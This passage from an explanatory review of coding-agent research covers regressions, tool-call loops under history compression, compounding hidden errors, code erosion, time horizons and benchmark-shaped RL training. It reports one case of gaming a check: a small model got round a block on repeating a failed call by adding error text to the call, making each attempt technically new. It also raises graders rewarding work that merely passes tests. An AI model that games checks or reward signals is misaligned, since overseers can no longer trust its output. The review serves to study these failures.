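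Some of the losses may be due to the test's design. Every task received the same follow-up requests, even where they made little sense. Converting text to numbers is harmless in a function that finds the largest number, but it could break one that counts the characters in "123". This might explain part of the drop after the third request, although a careful programmer would notice the conflict or ask about it. The tests also check only the original behaviour, so a model that ignored the request for a cache would lose no points. The figures therefore measure damage to the original behaviour, but not whether the model did the new work.

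### Reminding the model, or checking its work

If models broke earlier features because they forgot them, a reminder should help. Ma and colleagues tried adding a summary of all earlier requests to each new one. They also tried an automatic check that ran the original tests after each reply. If the pass rate had fallen and an earlier version had passed, the model tried once more, using that version, the number of failed tests and the current request. The check kept the second attempt only if it passed at least as many tests as the first.

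The researchers tried these remedies on two of the six models. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost between the first request and the last, so smaller is better. Comparing losses is fairer than comparing final scores because DeepSeek-V3 happened to start about three points higher in the runs with the remedies.

| Remedy | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 44.5 |
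| Summary of earlier requests | 11.1 | 40.3 |
| Test, roll back and retry | 3.2 | 28.8 |
| Both | 3.5 | 33.8 |

The summary made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V3 and a small one to Llama-3.1-8B, which supports the view that forgetting was a minor cause. Rolling back and retrying helped both models substantially. However, this method kept the better of two attempts on the same tests used for the final score, so it was bound to raise the score somewhat. A developer would get the same benefit only for behaviour that the project's own tests cover. The second attempt could also pass by leaving out part of the new request, and the experiment had no way to detect this.

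In Sutskever's story, the user does this check by noticing each bug. But the user sends the model back to the latest version instead of the last good one, so the model has to find a repair that satisfies both complaints. Neither study reproduces this exchange exactly. Wang-Lin and colleagues saw fixes appear and disappear, but they hid the history and the complaints. Ma and colleagues kept the history but sent feature requests instead of bug reports.

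### Taking the same step again

An agent can also get stuck in a loop without changing the program. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) counted a repeated tool call as a loop only if it returned the same result as before, so running a program's tests again after an edit is not a loop if the output has changed. One repeat with an unchanged result was enough to classify a run as looping, but looping runs of the Qwen3-8B model contained 6.5 on average.

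In one run, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool found the next unvisited server, and another marked a server as visited. The agent got a server's position and searched again without marking the server, so the tool returned the same position. The agent did this three times before it marked the server and moved on.

The example comes from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into tasks for agents with tools. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it could see its full history, and in 57.3% when the harness compressed that history by replacing the older part with a summary. Agents on long jobs need some form of compression because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The harness compressed the history whenever it exceeded 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words). It kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and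 the same model summarized everything in between. When the harness compressed at half that length, the loop rate was 64.7%.

To test whether the missing record caused the repeated calls, Chen and colleagues prepared two versions of 300 compressed histories, one with the agent's most recent completed call and its result and one without them. The model chose its next step eight times from each version. It repeated the call in 3.3% of the samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was removed.

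A model without the record is like someone who forgets why they walked into a room and goes back to their list, which still has the same first item. Nothing in the model's view shows that it has already taken the step, so the step looks as sensible as it did the first time.

Even the 3.3% rate adds up over a whole job. If an agent had that chance of repeating itself at each of 12 steps, about the average length of a run with the full history, it would repeat itself at least once in about a third of its runs (1 − 0.967¹² ≈ 0.33). The researchers measured a similar 29.0%, but the comparison is loose because the 3.3% covers only the most recent call and comes from compressed histories.

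Better summaries did not stop the loops. When the summary listed the actions the agent had tried, the loop rate was 62.7%, slightly higher than with an ordinary summary. In a quarter of all compressed runs, the model repeated a call whose exact text was still in its view. The record makes an immediate repeat much less likely, but the model doesn't use it reliably over many steps.

### Why a failed call invites its own repetition

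When a tool call fails, the harness usually adds the call and the error message to the history, on the assumption that the model will learn from the error. Gumaan (2026) tested that assumption in *Feedback That Backfires* on six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Gumaan measured how likely each model was to write a call that was sure to fail, before the attempt and again after the harness had recorded the failure.

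The record made the failed call more likely in all six models. The odds of each token in the call rose by a factor of about 2.8 on average. For a ten-token call, this would multiply the probability by about 30,000, though a call that was very unlikely to begin with could still be unlikely. Among four calls, including the correct one, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

Gumaan then separated two effects of the record, which contains the text of the call and also shows that the call failed. To isolate the effect of the text, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that gave no result. This version still produced 83% of the increase. Language models tend strongly to copy text they have just seen, and in these models that tendency outweighed whatever they learned from the error.

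This helps explain why telling a model not to repeat a failed call left the probability of a repeat almost unchanged. Gumaan also let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks. With the standard history, 31% of its failed calls were exact repeats of earlier failures, compared with 24% when the instruction was added. With so few tasks, that difference could be due to chance. The instruction did raise the share of tasks the model solved from 42% to 58%, but Gumaan could not identify why.

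Deleting the failed call from the history was much worse, and 80% of failed calls were then exact repeats. This seems to contradict the finding that the record encourages repetition, but in that experiment Gumaan supplied a mistake the model was unlikely to make by itself. In this one, the model made its own mistakes. It always chose its most likely reply, so when deleting the record returned it to the same point, it made the same call again. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that removing a record makes repeats more common.

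The best remedies kept the information that a call had failed but made the call harder to copy. When the harness replaced the call with a short description of what had gone wrong, repeats fell to 16%. Blocking the model from writing a failed call again cut repeats to 8%. Neither change raised the number of tasks the model solved. In one blocked run, the model kept a faulty command for saving a file and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, which made each attempt technically new. At this size, the model often failed for other reasons, and 18% of its actions were ordinary sentences where the harness expected a tool call.

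### Whether loops cause failure

Chen and colleagues compared runs with and without loops in six models, all with compressed histories, and found that runs with loops failed more often in every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model than the others discussed so far, failed 48% of the runs in which it looped and 12% of the rest. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 85% and 68%.

These figures alone cannot show that loops cause failure, because a hard task could make an agent more likely both to loop and to fail. Each repeat does use up one of a limited number of steps, but the agent might have wasted those steps in some other way.

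To test this, researchers have to reduce loops and measure the effect on success. Chen and colleagues reduced loops by training models on their own mistakes. Whenever a model had looped and later escaped, they paired the repeated step with the first new step that followed. Training then raised the new step's probability relative to the repeat's, mainly by making the repeat much less likely. In the server example, the model would learn to prefer marking the server over searching again. The method does not require knowing whether the run solved the task.

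| Model | Runs with loops, before and after training | Tasks solved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Qwen3-8B almost stopped looping but solved hardly any more tasks, while the two larger models each increased the share of tasks they solved by about seven percentage points.

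If loops caused the whole difference in failure rates between looping runs and other runs, we can roughly predict how much removing them should raise success. Qwen3-14B failed 70.8% of its looping runs and 47.7% of the others, a gap of 23.1 points. Training removed loops from 30.6% of its runs, so success should have risen by about 0.306 × 23.1, or 7.1 points. It rose by 7.2. The same calculation for Qwen3-8B predicts a rise of almost 9 points, but success rose by only 0.8. The close match for Qwen3-14B may be partly luck, because the failure rates and success rates come from different sets of tasks, and seven points is only about 21 of the 300 test tasks.

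Other results from the same study also suggest that loops were mostly a symptom of Qwen3-8B's problems rather than their cause, because its success rate rose while loops stayed common. Training it only on examples from other kinds of task left the loop rate at 55.3% but raised the success rate to 31.3%. Making its word choice more random raised the loop rate to 63.3% and the success rate to 29.3%.

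After training, Qwen3-8B also gave up the repeated step without necessarily finding a better one. When Chen and colleagues returned it to 250 points where it had looped before, it repeated itself less often but took the step that had originally ended the loop about as often as before. It declared the task done in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%, and its runs shrank from 15 steps to fewer than 5. Stopping early saves money, but it doesn't solve a task that the model can't do. A stronger model is more likely to use the saved steps well, which may be why Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B gained more.

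Reducing loops can be worthwhile even when the success rate stays the same. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions, a version of Qwen3-8B with broader training looped in 1.2% of runs, down from 22.4%, and was just as accurate.

### What carries over to the strongest models

Most of these measurements come from models that were small or old by the end of 2026. Wang-Lin and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B. The strongest models in the eight-request study were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024. Gumaan's largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers who trained models to stop looping used models of up to 32 billion parameters.

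In these studies, stronger models generally did better. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 lost 18 and 12 points over eight requests, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 44.5. Under compression, the loop rate was 57.3% for Qwen3-8B and 38.5% for Qwen3-32B. In Gumaan's experiments, the larger model in each family was less likely to repeat a failed call. A straight line through the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moved that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan argues against using it as a prediction.

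The Gemini experiments give the best evidence on more capable models. Of the three Gemini models that Chen and colleagues ran both with and without compression, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least with its full history, but compression raised its loop rate by the largest factor, 2.9. The researchers compressed the Gemini histories at only 1,400 tokens, about two pages of text, because the models finished their tasks quickly. They also counted only runs long enough to trigger compression, which were probably the harder ones. The result shows that a strong model can still lose track of its work when its history is compressed, but the size of the increase may not apply to an agent that works through hundreds of pages before its harness compresses anything.

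The closest evidence on regressions caused by newer models is METR's review, in which maintainers rejected some patches for breaking other code. Its agents used models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and made a single attempt each, so the review doesn't measure how often a model would bring back an old bug after a second complaint.

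## How unnoticed mistakes add up over a long job

The strongest models of late 2026 also break their own earlier work. The most detailed count comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, in which Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, long series of requests on the same project. The agents had to keep building on their own work and were never told whether it was correct. They completed 95% of the requests on average when they took them one at a time, but only 51% of the series.

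### Twenty requests in a row

The benchmark, BOBA-Bench, came out in November 2026 and has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Cuadron and Gupta, of Amazon, built the chains by finding places where a project's developers had changed the program and its tests together. A language model used the new tests to write a request for each change, without seeing the developers' code, and three models then had to agree that the request was specific enough. A chain entered the benchmark only if the developers' own changes passed every test at every stage. The median request requires changing 73 lines of code, compared with seven for a task in SWE-bench Verified.

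Suppose the project is a program that tracks a library's loans. The third request asks for a limit of five books per reader, and the agent writes a check that lets a sixth book through. The agent's own tests pass, so it submits the change. A grader runs hidden tests for this request, the earlier requests and the program's original features, but the agent never receives the results. The fourth request asks for a list of readers who have reached their limit. The agent starts a new conversation with the code as it left it and builds the list on the faulty check. It has no memory of writing that check and has not been told that 16 more requests will follow.

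A chain counts as complete if the code passes every test after request 20, so an agent can fix an early mistake later and still succeed. The stricter count requires every request to pass when the agent submits it, and no test that has passed can later fail. Each agent attempted each chain eight times.

| Agent | Chains complete at the end | Chains with no fault on the way | Attempts that broke a working test |
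|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |
| Average of all ten | 51% | 40% | 35% |

Most of the tests that broke checked work the agent itself had done for earlier requests. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators (labels that alter how a function behaves) so that programmers could combine them. It looked through the project's history for older behaviour to preserve, found that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit", and concluded that it could redesign them freely. But GPT-5.6 had added them itself for request 8, and the redesign broke two of that request's tests.

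### What compounding predicts

As long as a chain had no earlier fault, the agents failed about 3% to 6% of requests. An agent that fails 3% of requests has a 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, chance of getting all 20 requests in a chain right. At 6%, the chance is 0.94²⁰, or 29%. The measured share of chains without a fault ranged from 55.8% down to 27.5%. Cuadron and Gupta did the calculation with each model's exact failure rate, and the result was within three percentage points of the measured share for all ten models.

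The close match shows only that the failure rate stayed fairly level, because the share of chains still without a fault is always the product of the success rates at each step. The failure rate even rose a little. GPT-6 Astra's was 3.3% over the first five requests and 6.7% over the last five, and no model had a lower rate at the end than at the beginning. A fall would have been less surprising, because hard chains drop out of this count at their first fault and leave the easier ones. Later requests therefore probably carried more risk, perhaps because the programs had grown.

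The gap between 95% and 51% is smaller than compounding alone would produce. An agent that gets each request right 95% of the time would finish only 36% of chains without a fault, even if it had no special weakness in long jobs. The agents did better than that because they sometimes repaired their mistakes.

Some of the failures came from flaws in the benchmark. A model judge examined the doubtful cases among 4,787 failed requests and confirmed 795, about a sixth of all the failures, in which a hidden test was stricter than the request or contradicted it. If a sixth of a 5% failure rate were due to such tests, the true rate would be about 4.2%, and the expected share of chains with no failures would be 43% instead of 36%. No person has yet reviewed the requests systematically. Many of the projects are also small, with a median starting size of about 420 lines of code, so the rates may not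 hold for a large company's software.

### What a hidden mistake does to the next request

Compounding assumes that one failure has no effect on the next. To test whether an unnoticed mistake makes later work worse, Cuadron and Gupta separated two factors that are mixed together in a chain of tasks: who wrote the existing code and whether it was correct.

Researchers first had agents handle a request that built on correct code, written either by the developers or by the agent, which retried until its code passed all the tests. Success on that request averaged only one point lower with the agents' code, and no model lost more than 3.6 points. The comparison leaves out projects in which an agent never produced a correct version to build on, which made up 40 to 64 of the 140, depending on the model. The agents may have written their worst code in those projects.

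The second comparison used code that contained a mistake the agent had missed. The next request failed much more often, even though Cuadron and Gupta counted only that request's own tests. Part of the increase came from later requests tending to be harder when they follow a mistake, so for three models they reran the same requests from the developers' correct code.

| Model | Failure rate after a correct request | Failure rate after an unnoticed mistake | Same requests as in the previous column, from the developers' code |
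|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The last two columns give the fairer comparison. The mistake added 8.7 points for Fable 5, 15.0 for GPT-6 Astra and 19.4 for Kimi K3, though the true figure for Fable 5 could be zero. These extra failures can't lower the strict score, which the chain already lost at the first mistake, but they make a full recovery less likely. Only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, mostly within a request or two.

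### Why the agents don't notice

The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but a passing run was almost no evidence that the submission was correct. Submissions made after a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. An agent that has misread "at most five books" as "at most six" will write a test that allows six, and the test will pass.

A second agent was little help as a reviewer. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of the ten models 2,180 finished pieces of work, half of them wrong, and asked whether each was correct. On average the models were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models approved 77% to 95% of the wrong work, and the OpenAI models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work. The agents that produced the wrong pieces had believed them complete, so the errors were probably harder to spot than ordinary ones. The 53%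 therefore does not mean that models cannot find bugs in general.

The result is still discouraging for using one agent to supervise another. Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, caught about 23% of the wrong work and rejected about 8% of the correct work. At those rates, if 9 of 100 submissions were wrong, it would catch about two of them and reject about seven correct ones.

Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, studied mistakes that no test covered at the time. They collected 212 cases in which developers changed an open-source project and later had to repair a defect the change had introduced. In one, developers changed how the testing tool pytest recognises isolated Python installations. The new method missed those made with the program conda, and users reported the problem 23 days later. Each agent received the original task with no hint of the defect.

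Eleven models solved the original task in 60.7% of cases on average, but they both solved it and avoided the defect in only 14.8%. When Patel and colleagues described the defect to them, the models succeeded in 91.2% of cases, so they were evidently able to make these repairs. The 14.8% figure doesn't show that models have less foresight than people, because human developers and reviewers had missed every one of these defects. If the researchers had selected cases in which a developer had foreseen the problem, the human score would have been 100%.

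### What an outside check recovers

To measure how much an outside check would help, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent after each failed request only that verification had failed, and gave it one chance to repair the work. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59% on average. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across models, and for three of the ten it was small enough to be chance. But the repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which a working test broke.

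After a successful repair, the next request failed about as rarely as it did on correct code. Starting a new conversation on the same faulty code without telling the model that something was wrong didn't help, so the improvement came from the information. More precise information helped more, and naming the failing test once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that something was wrong. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, even eight rounds of the vaguer message left more than 40% of the mistakes in place. Ma and colleagues' remedy of running the old tests and rolling back also helped by supplying a verdict that the model could not reach by itself.

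In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) compared general advice to test with information about which tests to check. Their main experiment ran a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Without help, the agent's patches broke 6.08% of the tests that had passed before. Adding a list that matched each source file to its tests cut this to 1.82%, while a general instruction to write tests first raised it to 9.94%. The list mostly prevented large accidents, in which one patch broke hundreds of tests. The number of patches that broke at least one test fell only from 26 to 25, and the agent solved no more tasks than before.

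### Whether agents leave worse code behind

Cuadron and Gupta found that correct agent code is almost as good to build on as human code, which seems to conflict with the wide gap between strict and lenient scores in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026). That benchmark has agents write a program from scratch and then extend it two to seven times. The instructions describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal structure and must build on it in later steps. One program starts as a search tool for Python code and later has to handle JavaScript, C++, Go, Rust and Java. If the agent has written Python's rules into every part of the tool, each new language requires a large rewrite.

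Besides correctness, Orlanski and colleagues measured what they call structural erosion, the extent to which a program's complexity piles up in a few functions. They start with a function's cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through it and grows with every "if" and every loop. Its mass is

mass = complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Take a program with one 100-line function of complexity 12 and four 25-line functions of complexity 3. The large function has a mass of 12 × 10 = 120 and each small one 3 × 5 = 15, so erosion is 120 / 180, or 67%.

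That is close to the 68% average for the agents' programs. The average for 473 human-written projects was 34%. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' programs and 53% of the human projects. In one program, a central function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines in the first version to 240 in the seventh extension. GPT-5.5 and two other OpenAI models started with cleaner code when instructed to avoid bloat, but the code still deteriorated in most cases, and the models passed fewer checkpoints on average under the strict rule.

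These findings describe the state of the code but don't show that it caused later failures, because Orlanski and colleagues never gave agents the same later step on top of well-structured code. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) made a similar comparison in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They built 100 series of three changes from 50 projects and had each agent make the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier work and once on top of its own. Five coding systems with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 1,996 such pairs of runs.

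Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own earlier code than when they built on the developers' code. When earlier tests also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points. In two-thirds of the paired comparisons, the agent's code already failed earlier tests, and only 1.9% of those runs ended with everything working. Where the agent's code passed all earlier tests and the new task was not already done, agents did slightly better on their own code than on the developers', by 2.7 points, with an uncertainty range from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better.

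Pan and colleagues' findings therefore support Cuadron and Gupta's, and neither study contradicts SlopCodeBench, because an agent can still extend another agent's code when it is correct but long-winded and badly organised. Pan and colleagues also looked for properties of an agent's change that made the next task harder, including its size and complexity, and found none. However, simpler changes were associated with more cases in which only the agent's own history led to success.

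Disagreement could still appear over longer periods. Pan and colleagues followed three changes, and Cuadron and Gupta's comparison of correct code covered at most 14 requests. Both studies measured the burden the code puts on an agent, but not the effort a person needs to read a 240-line function. The maintainers in METR's review rejected some working patches for their style.

### How success falls as tasks get longer

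METR introduced a different measure for long jobs in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task, then fits a curve relating that time to a model's success rate. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it gives 80%.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant failure rate might explain these curves. If a model has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, its success halves with each further horizon, from 50% at one horizon to 25% at two and 12.5% at three. For a task of length *t* and a 50% horizon *H*,

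chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*H*).

Setting this to 0.8 gives *t* = *H* × log 0.8 / log 0.5, or 0.32 × *H*.

A chain of requests with a steady failure rate works the same way. An agent that fails 5% of requests has a 50% chance of getting through about 13.5 without a fault and an 80% chance of getting through about 4. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that, under this assumption, the horizon is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate per step. Halving the failure rate to 2.5% would stretch the 13.5 requests to about 27, so a modest gain in reliability can look like a leap in the length of job that a model can do.

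Claude Opus 4.5 failed short tasks more often than the constant-rate formula predicts. On METR's original set of tasks, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes. The formula gives a 94% chance of success at that length, so Opus 4.5 failed about three times as often as predicted (20% against 6%). Earlier models had missed in the same direction, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, where the formula predicts roughly three.

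Ord has since dropped the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he proposes that the failure rate falls during a task, building on a curve by Gus Hamilton that lets the rate change. This model predicts lower success than the constant-rate model on tasks shorter than an agent's 50% horizon and higher success on longer ones.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that METR's curves can't settle whether the failure rate declines as a task goes on, because tasks also differ from one another. Suppose half of all tasks are fragile, with the chance of success halving every 10 minutes, and the other half are sturdy, with it halving every 10 hours. The failure rate within each group is constant. But across all tasks, 26% of attempts fail in the first 10 minutes, 18% of the remaining ones in the next 10, and 11% of those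 still remaining in the 10 after that. The overall rate falls because attempts at fragile tasks tend to fail first, so a growing share of the remaining attempts are at sturdy tasks.

BOBA-Bench suggests that differences between tasks are part of the explanation. The failure rate per request didn't fall as the chains went on, but some chains were much harder than others. On the first attempt, all ten models failed 44 of the 280 chains and all ten completed 46, whereas chance alone would have produced fewer than one of each. This is only suggestive, because METR's tasks are single jobs with no fresh start along the way. If it carries over, Opus 4.5 missed the formula because some half-hour tasks were unusually hard for it regardless of length, and small random slips can't explain that part of the failures. That would fit the jagged abilities that Sutskever found confusing.

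### Checking or skill

These results suggest an alternative to the explanation that training leaves models with narrow skills. An agent can be good at each part of a job and still fail the whole because it doesn't notice its rare mistakes. Such an agent would score well on single-patch benchmarks but disappoint people who give it a week's work, even if its training had nothing to do with the benchmarks.

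The evidence supports this explanation only in part. If checking were the whole problem, telling the agents about each mistake should have removed most of the failures. But with one message and one repair attempt per failed request, 41% of chains remained incomplete. Depending on the set-up, the agents repaired between a tenth and a half of their mistakes after the bare message, and at most about half when Cuadron and Gupta named the failing test. Patel and colleagues' 91.2% came from models given a full description of the defect, which is much more than a user who sees a wrong result can usually give.

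The 95% success rate also comes from requests that spell out the required behaviour and the names of the functions to create. Models do best with such requests, so BOBA-Bench can't show whether their skill would carry over to vaguer or less familiar work. In SWE-CoWork, agents had to find the requirements themselves, but having all of them in writing didn't raise the number of completed assignments.

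Poor checking could be a result of training. In reinforcement learning, a grader decides whether the work is correct, so a model might become good at producing work that passes without learning to judge it. Cuadron and Gupta didn't test this, though they ask developers to give certifying a request as much priority as carrying it out. A developer could find out by training one copy of a model to predict the grader's verdict on its own work and another copy on more of the usual tasks. If only the first copy finished more chains, the second copy's extra practice at writing code would not have fixed the weakness.

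## Training tasks modelled on benchmarks

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from differences between the scores its attempts receive, so the tasks and the grader's rules determine what it can learn. A numerical example of one training round shows how.

### One round of training

The calendar library that rejects 29 February 2028 could also be used as a training task. The environment gives the model the bug report, the old code and the tools to edit and run it. The model makes several separate attempts, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random. Out of four attempts, one might repair the date check and pass every test, another might edit the wrong function, a third might accept 29 February but also start accepting 31 April, and the last might run out of steps. Under SWE-bench's all-or-nothing rule, the grader would score them 1, 0, 0 and 0.

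GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RL method, compares each score with the others for the same task:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

The average here is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, is 0.433. The passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73, and each of the others has −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. In its simplest form, the update to the model's parameters is

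change = step size × average over the attempts of (advantage × the direction that makes the attempt more likely).

When one of four attempts passes, training makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely and everything in the other three less likely. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model.

This signal is crude. The attempt that accepts 31 April was one condition away from a correct repair, but training discourages it as strongly as the attempt that ran out of steps. If the passing attempt wasted ten steps on an irrelevant file, training makes those steps more likely too. These errors mostly even out over thousands of tasks, because useful steps appear in passing attempts more often than useless steps do.

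| Passing attempts out of four | Advantage of each passing attempt | Advantage of each failing attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

If all four attempts pass or all four fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers take this into account when choosing tasks, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI companies in early 2026. Several interviewees wanted a model to pass a new task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, the chance of at least one success is only about 8% in four attempts, but about 73% in 64. One interviewee suggested also including some tasks that the model always fails, since it may learn to solve them after practising on easier ones. Once the model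 passes a task about 70% of the time, developers might swap it for a harder one.

Training doesn't reward qualities that the grader ignores. Suppose a model writes four patches that all pass the tests, but only two are tidy. All four score 1, so the update doesn't favour the tidy ones. Through such training, a model could become very good at passing tests without getting any better at writing patches that maintainers would merge.

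### Who chooses the tasks

Developers could use almost any text they had for pre-training, but they have to build most RL tasks from scratch (Kourabi and Patel, 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science*, SemiAnalysis). Kourabi and Patel also claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came from later training alone. If so, whoever picked the RL tasks had a large influence on what those models became good at.

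Good RL tasks and good benchmark tasks both need clear instructions and a program that can score the result, so they would look alike even if nobody at the company cared about benchmark scores. Barber and Denain report that mathematics and coding came first, and that maths tasks are easy to produce because their answers are easy to check. Work without a clean test of success, such as choosing between two designs that both function, is harder to turn into either kind of task.

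Sutskever suspected that the wish for good scores also plays a part. He told Dwarkesh Patel that companies collect every competitive programming problem they can find and then generate variations. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that teams "inevitably" build environments close to the benchmarks, and he called training on the test set "a new art form". Both men know the industry well, but they were giving opinions rather than measurements.

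The public part of the market provides firmer evidence. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) offered bounties for building environments for its public hub, including ones based on popular benchmarks. Simple jobs paid $100 to $500, and harder ones $1,000 to more than $5,000. For the harder jobs, anyone who rebuilt an established benchmark had to reproduce its known scores for several models. The company said it had already used environments and evals from the hub to train and test its model INTELLECT-3.

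One of these jobs, Algora's *IF-RLVR/Bench*, offers $200 for an environment that uses the code of IFBench, a benchmark from the research institute Ai2, and lists its purpose as "Train". According to Hugging Face's *Exploring Environments Hub*, other benchmarks on the hub were there for evaluation, including the mathematics competition AIME and Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks they do by typing commands. A developer could still train on them, because the same package works for both training and evaluation.

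The leading companies buy most of their training tasks privately. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though rare, complex software tasks can reach $20,000. The environment in which a model does the tasks costs extra. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good copy of a product such as the chat service Slack. Sellers charge four to five times as much for exclusive rights, so a company that wants to save money can end up training on the same tasks as its rivals. One startup employee estimated that customers ask for training environments 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks.

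### Training sets in the format of SWE-bench

Published training sets for coding agents closely copy the format of SWE-bench. Kourabi and Patel describe how one of them, a collection of Python tasks called SWE-rebench, was built automatically. The process started with 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 repositories and kept those that had resolved a well-described problem and changed the project's tests. A language model then wrote the installation instructions for each task. As in SWE-bench, a task was valid only if the human repair made at least one failing test pass and broke no other test. In the end, 21,336 tasks remained, about 5% of the original pull requests.

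SWE-smith, another collection, is made by adding bugs to working code. A program might swap the two branches of an "if" statement or delete a loop, and the result becomes a task if it breaks at least one existing test. Companies train on sets of similar size. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, compared with the 2,294 tasks in the original SWE-bench.

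A benchmark can also influence training when researchers use it to decide which method works best. *SERA* (2026), an open recipe for training coding agents, uses SWE-bench Verified for all its evaluations because that benchmark lets it compare against more methods and models. This is sensible, but if every team makes the same choice, a recipe that makes an agent better at handling vague requests without raising its SWE-bench score will look like a failure.

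These are direct signs that developers train on tasks modelled on benchmarks. The evidence on whether this inflates the scores is less direct.

### How far scores fall on changed tasks

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. In "benchmaxxing", developers train towards a benchmark, for example with similar tasks, without using the test tasks themselves. In "benchleaking", the test tasks get into the training data. Sutskever was describing benchmaxxing. Both would make a model score higher on the familiar tasks than on slightly different ones, so this gap cannot show which occurred.

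*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures such a gap by disguising the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The agent saw new names for files, classes and functions, so that a class called QuerySet might appear as LedgerSuite. The researchers also reworded the bug reports, reordered parts of files and rewrote the code around each bug without changing what it did. All four models solved fewer tasks, and the new names caused most of the drop. In one case, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same patch.

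To check whether the disguise itself made the tasks harder, the researchers tried it on 110 tasks from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, which supports their view that the models had relied on familiarity. But the control is small. If successes had fallen by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would still have solved 14 or 15 disguised tasks, and chance could hide a difference of that size.

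Familiarity with these projects could come from pre-training, because public text and code mention them constantly. This explanation applies less to DeepSWE, the 113-task benchmark on which GPT-5.5 once led by sixteen points. Its tasks are original changes that no project has merged, according to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026). MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks, for example by demanding lowercase file names, and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports how two Chinese models performed on both versions.

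| Change to the tasks | Model | Original | Changed | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised projects (SWE-bench Verified) | GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Disguised projects | GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
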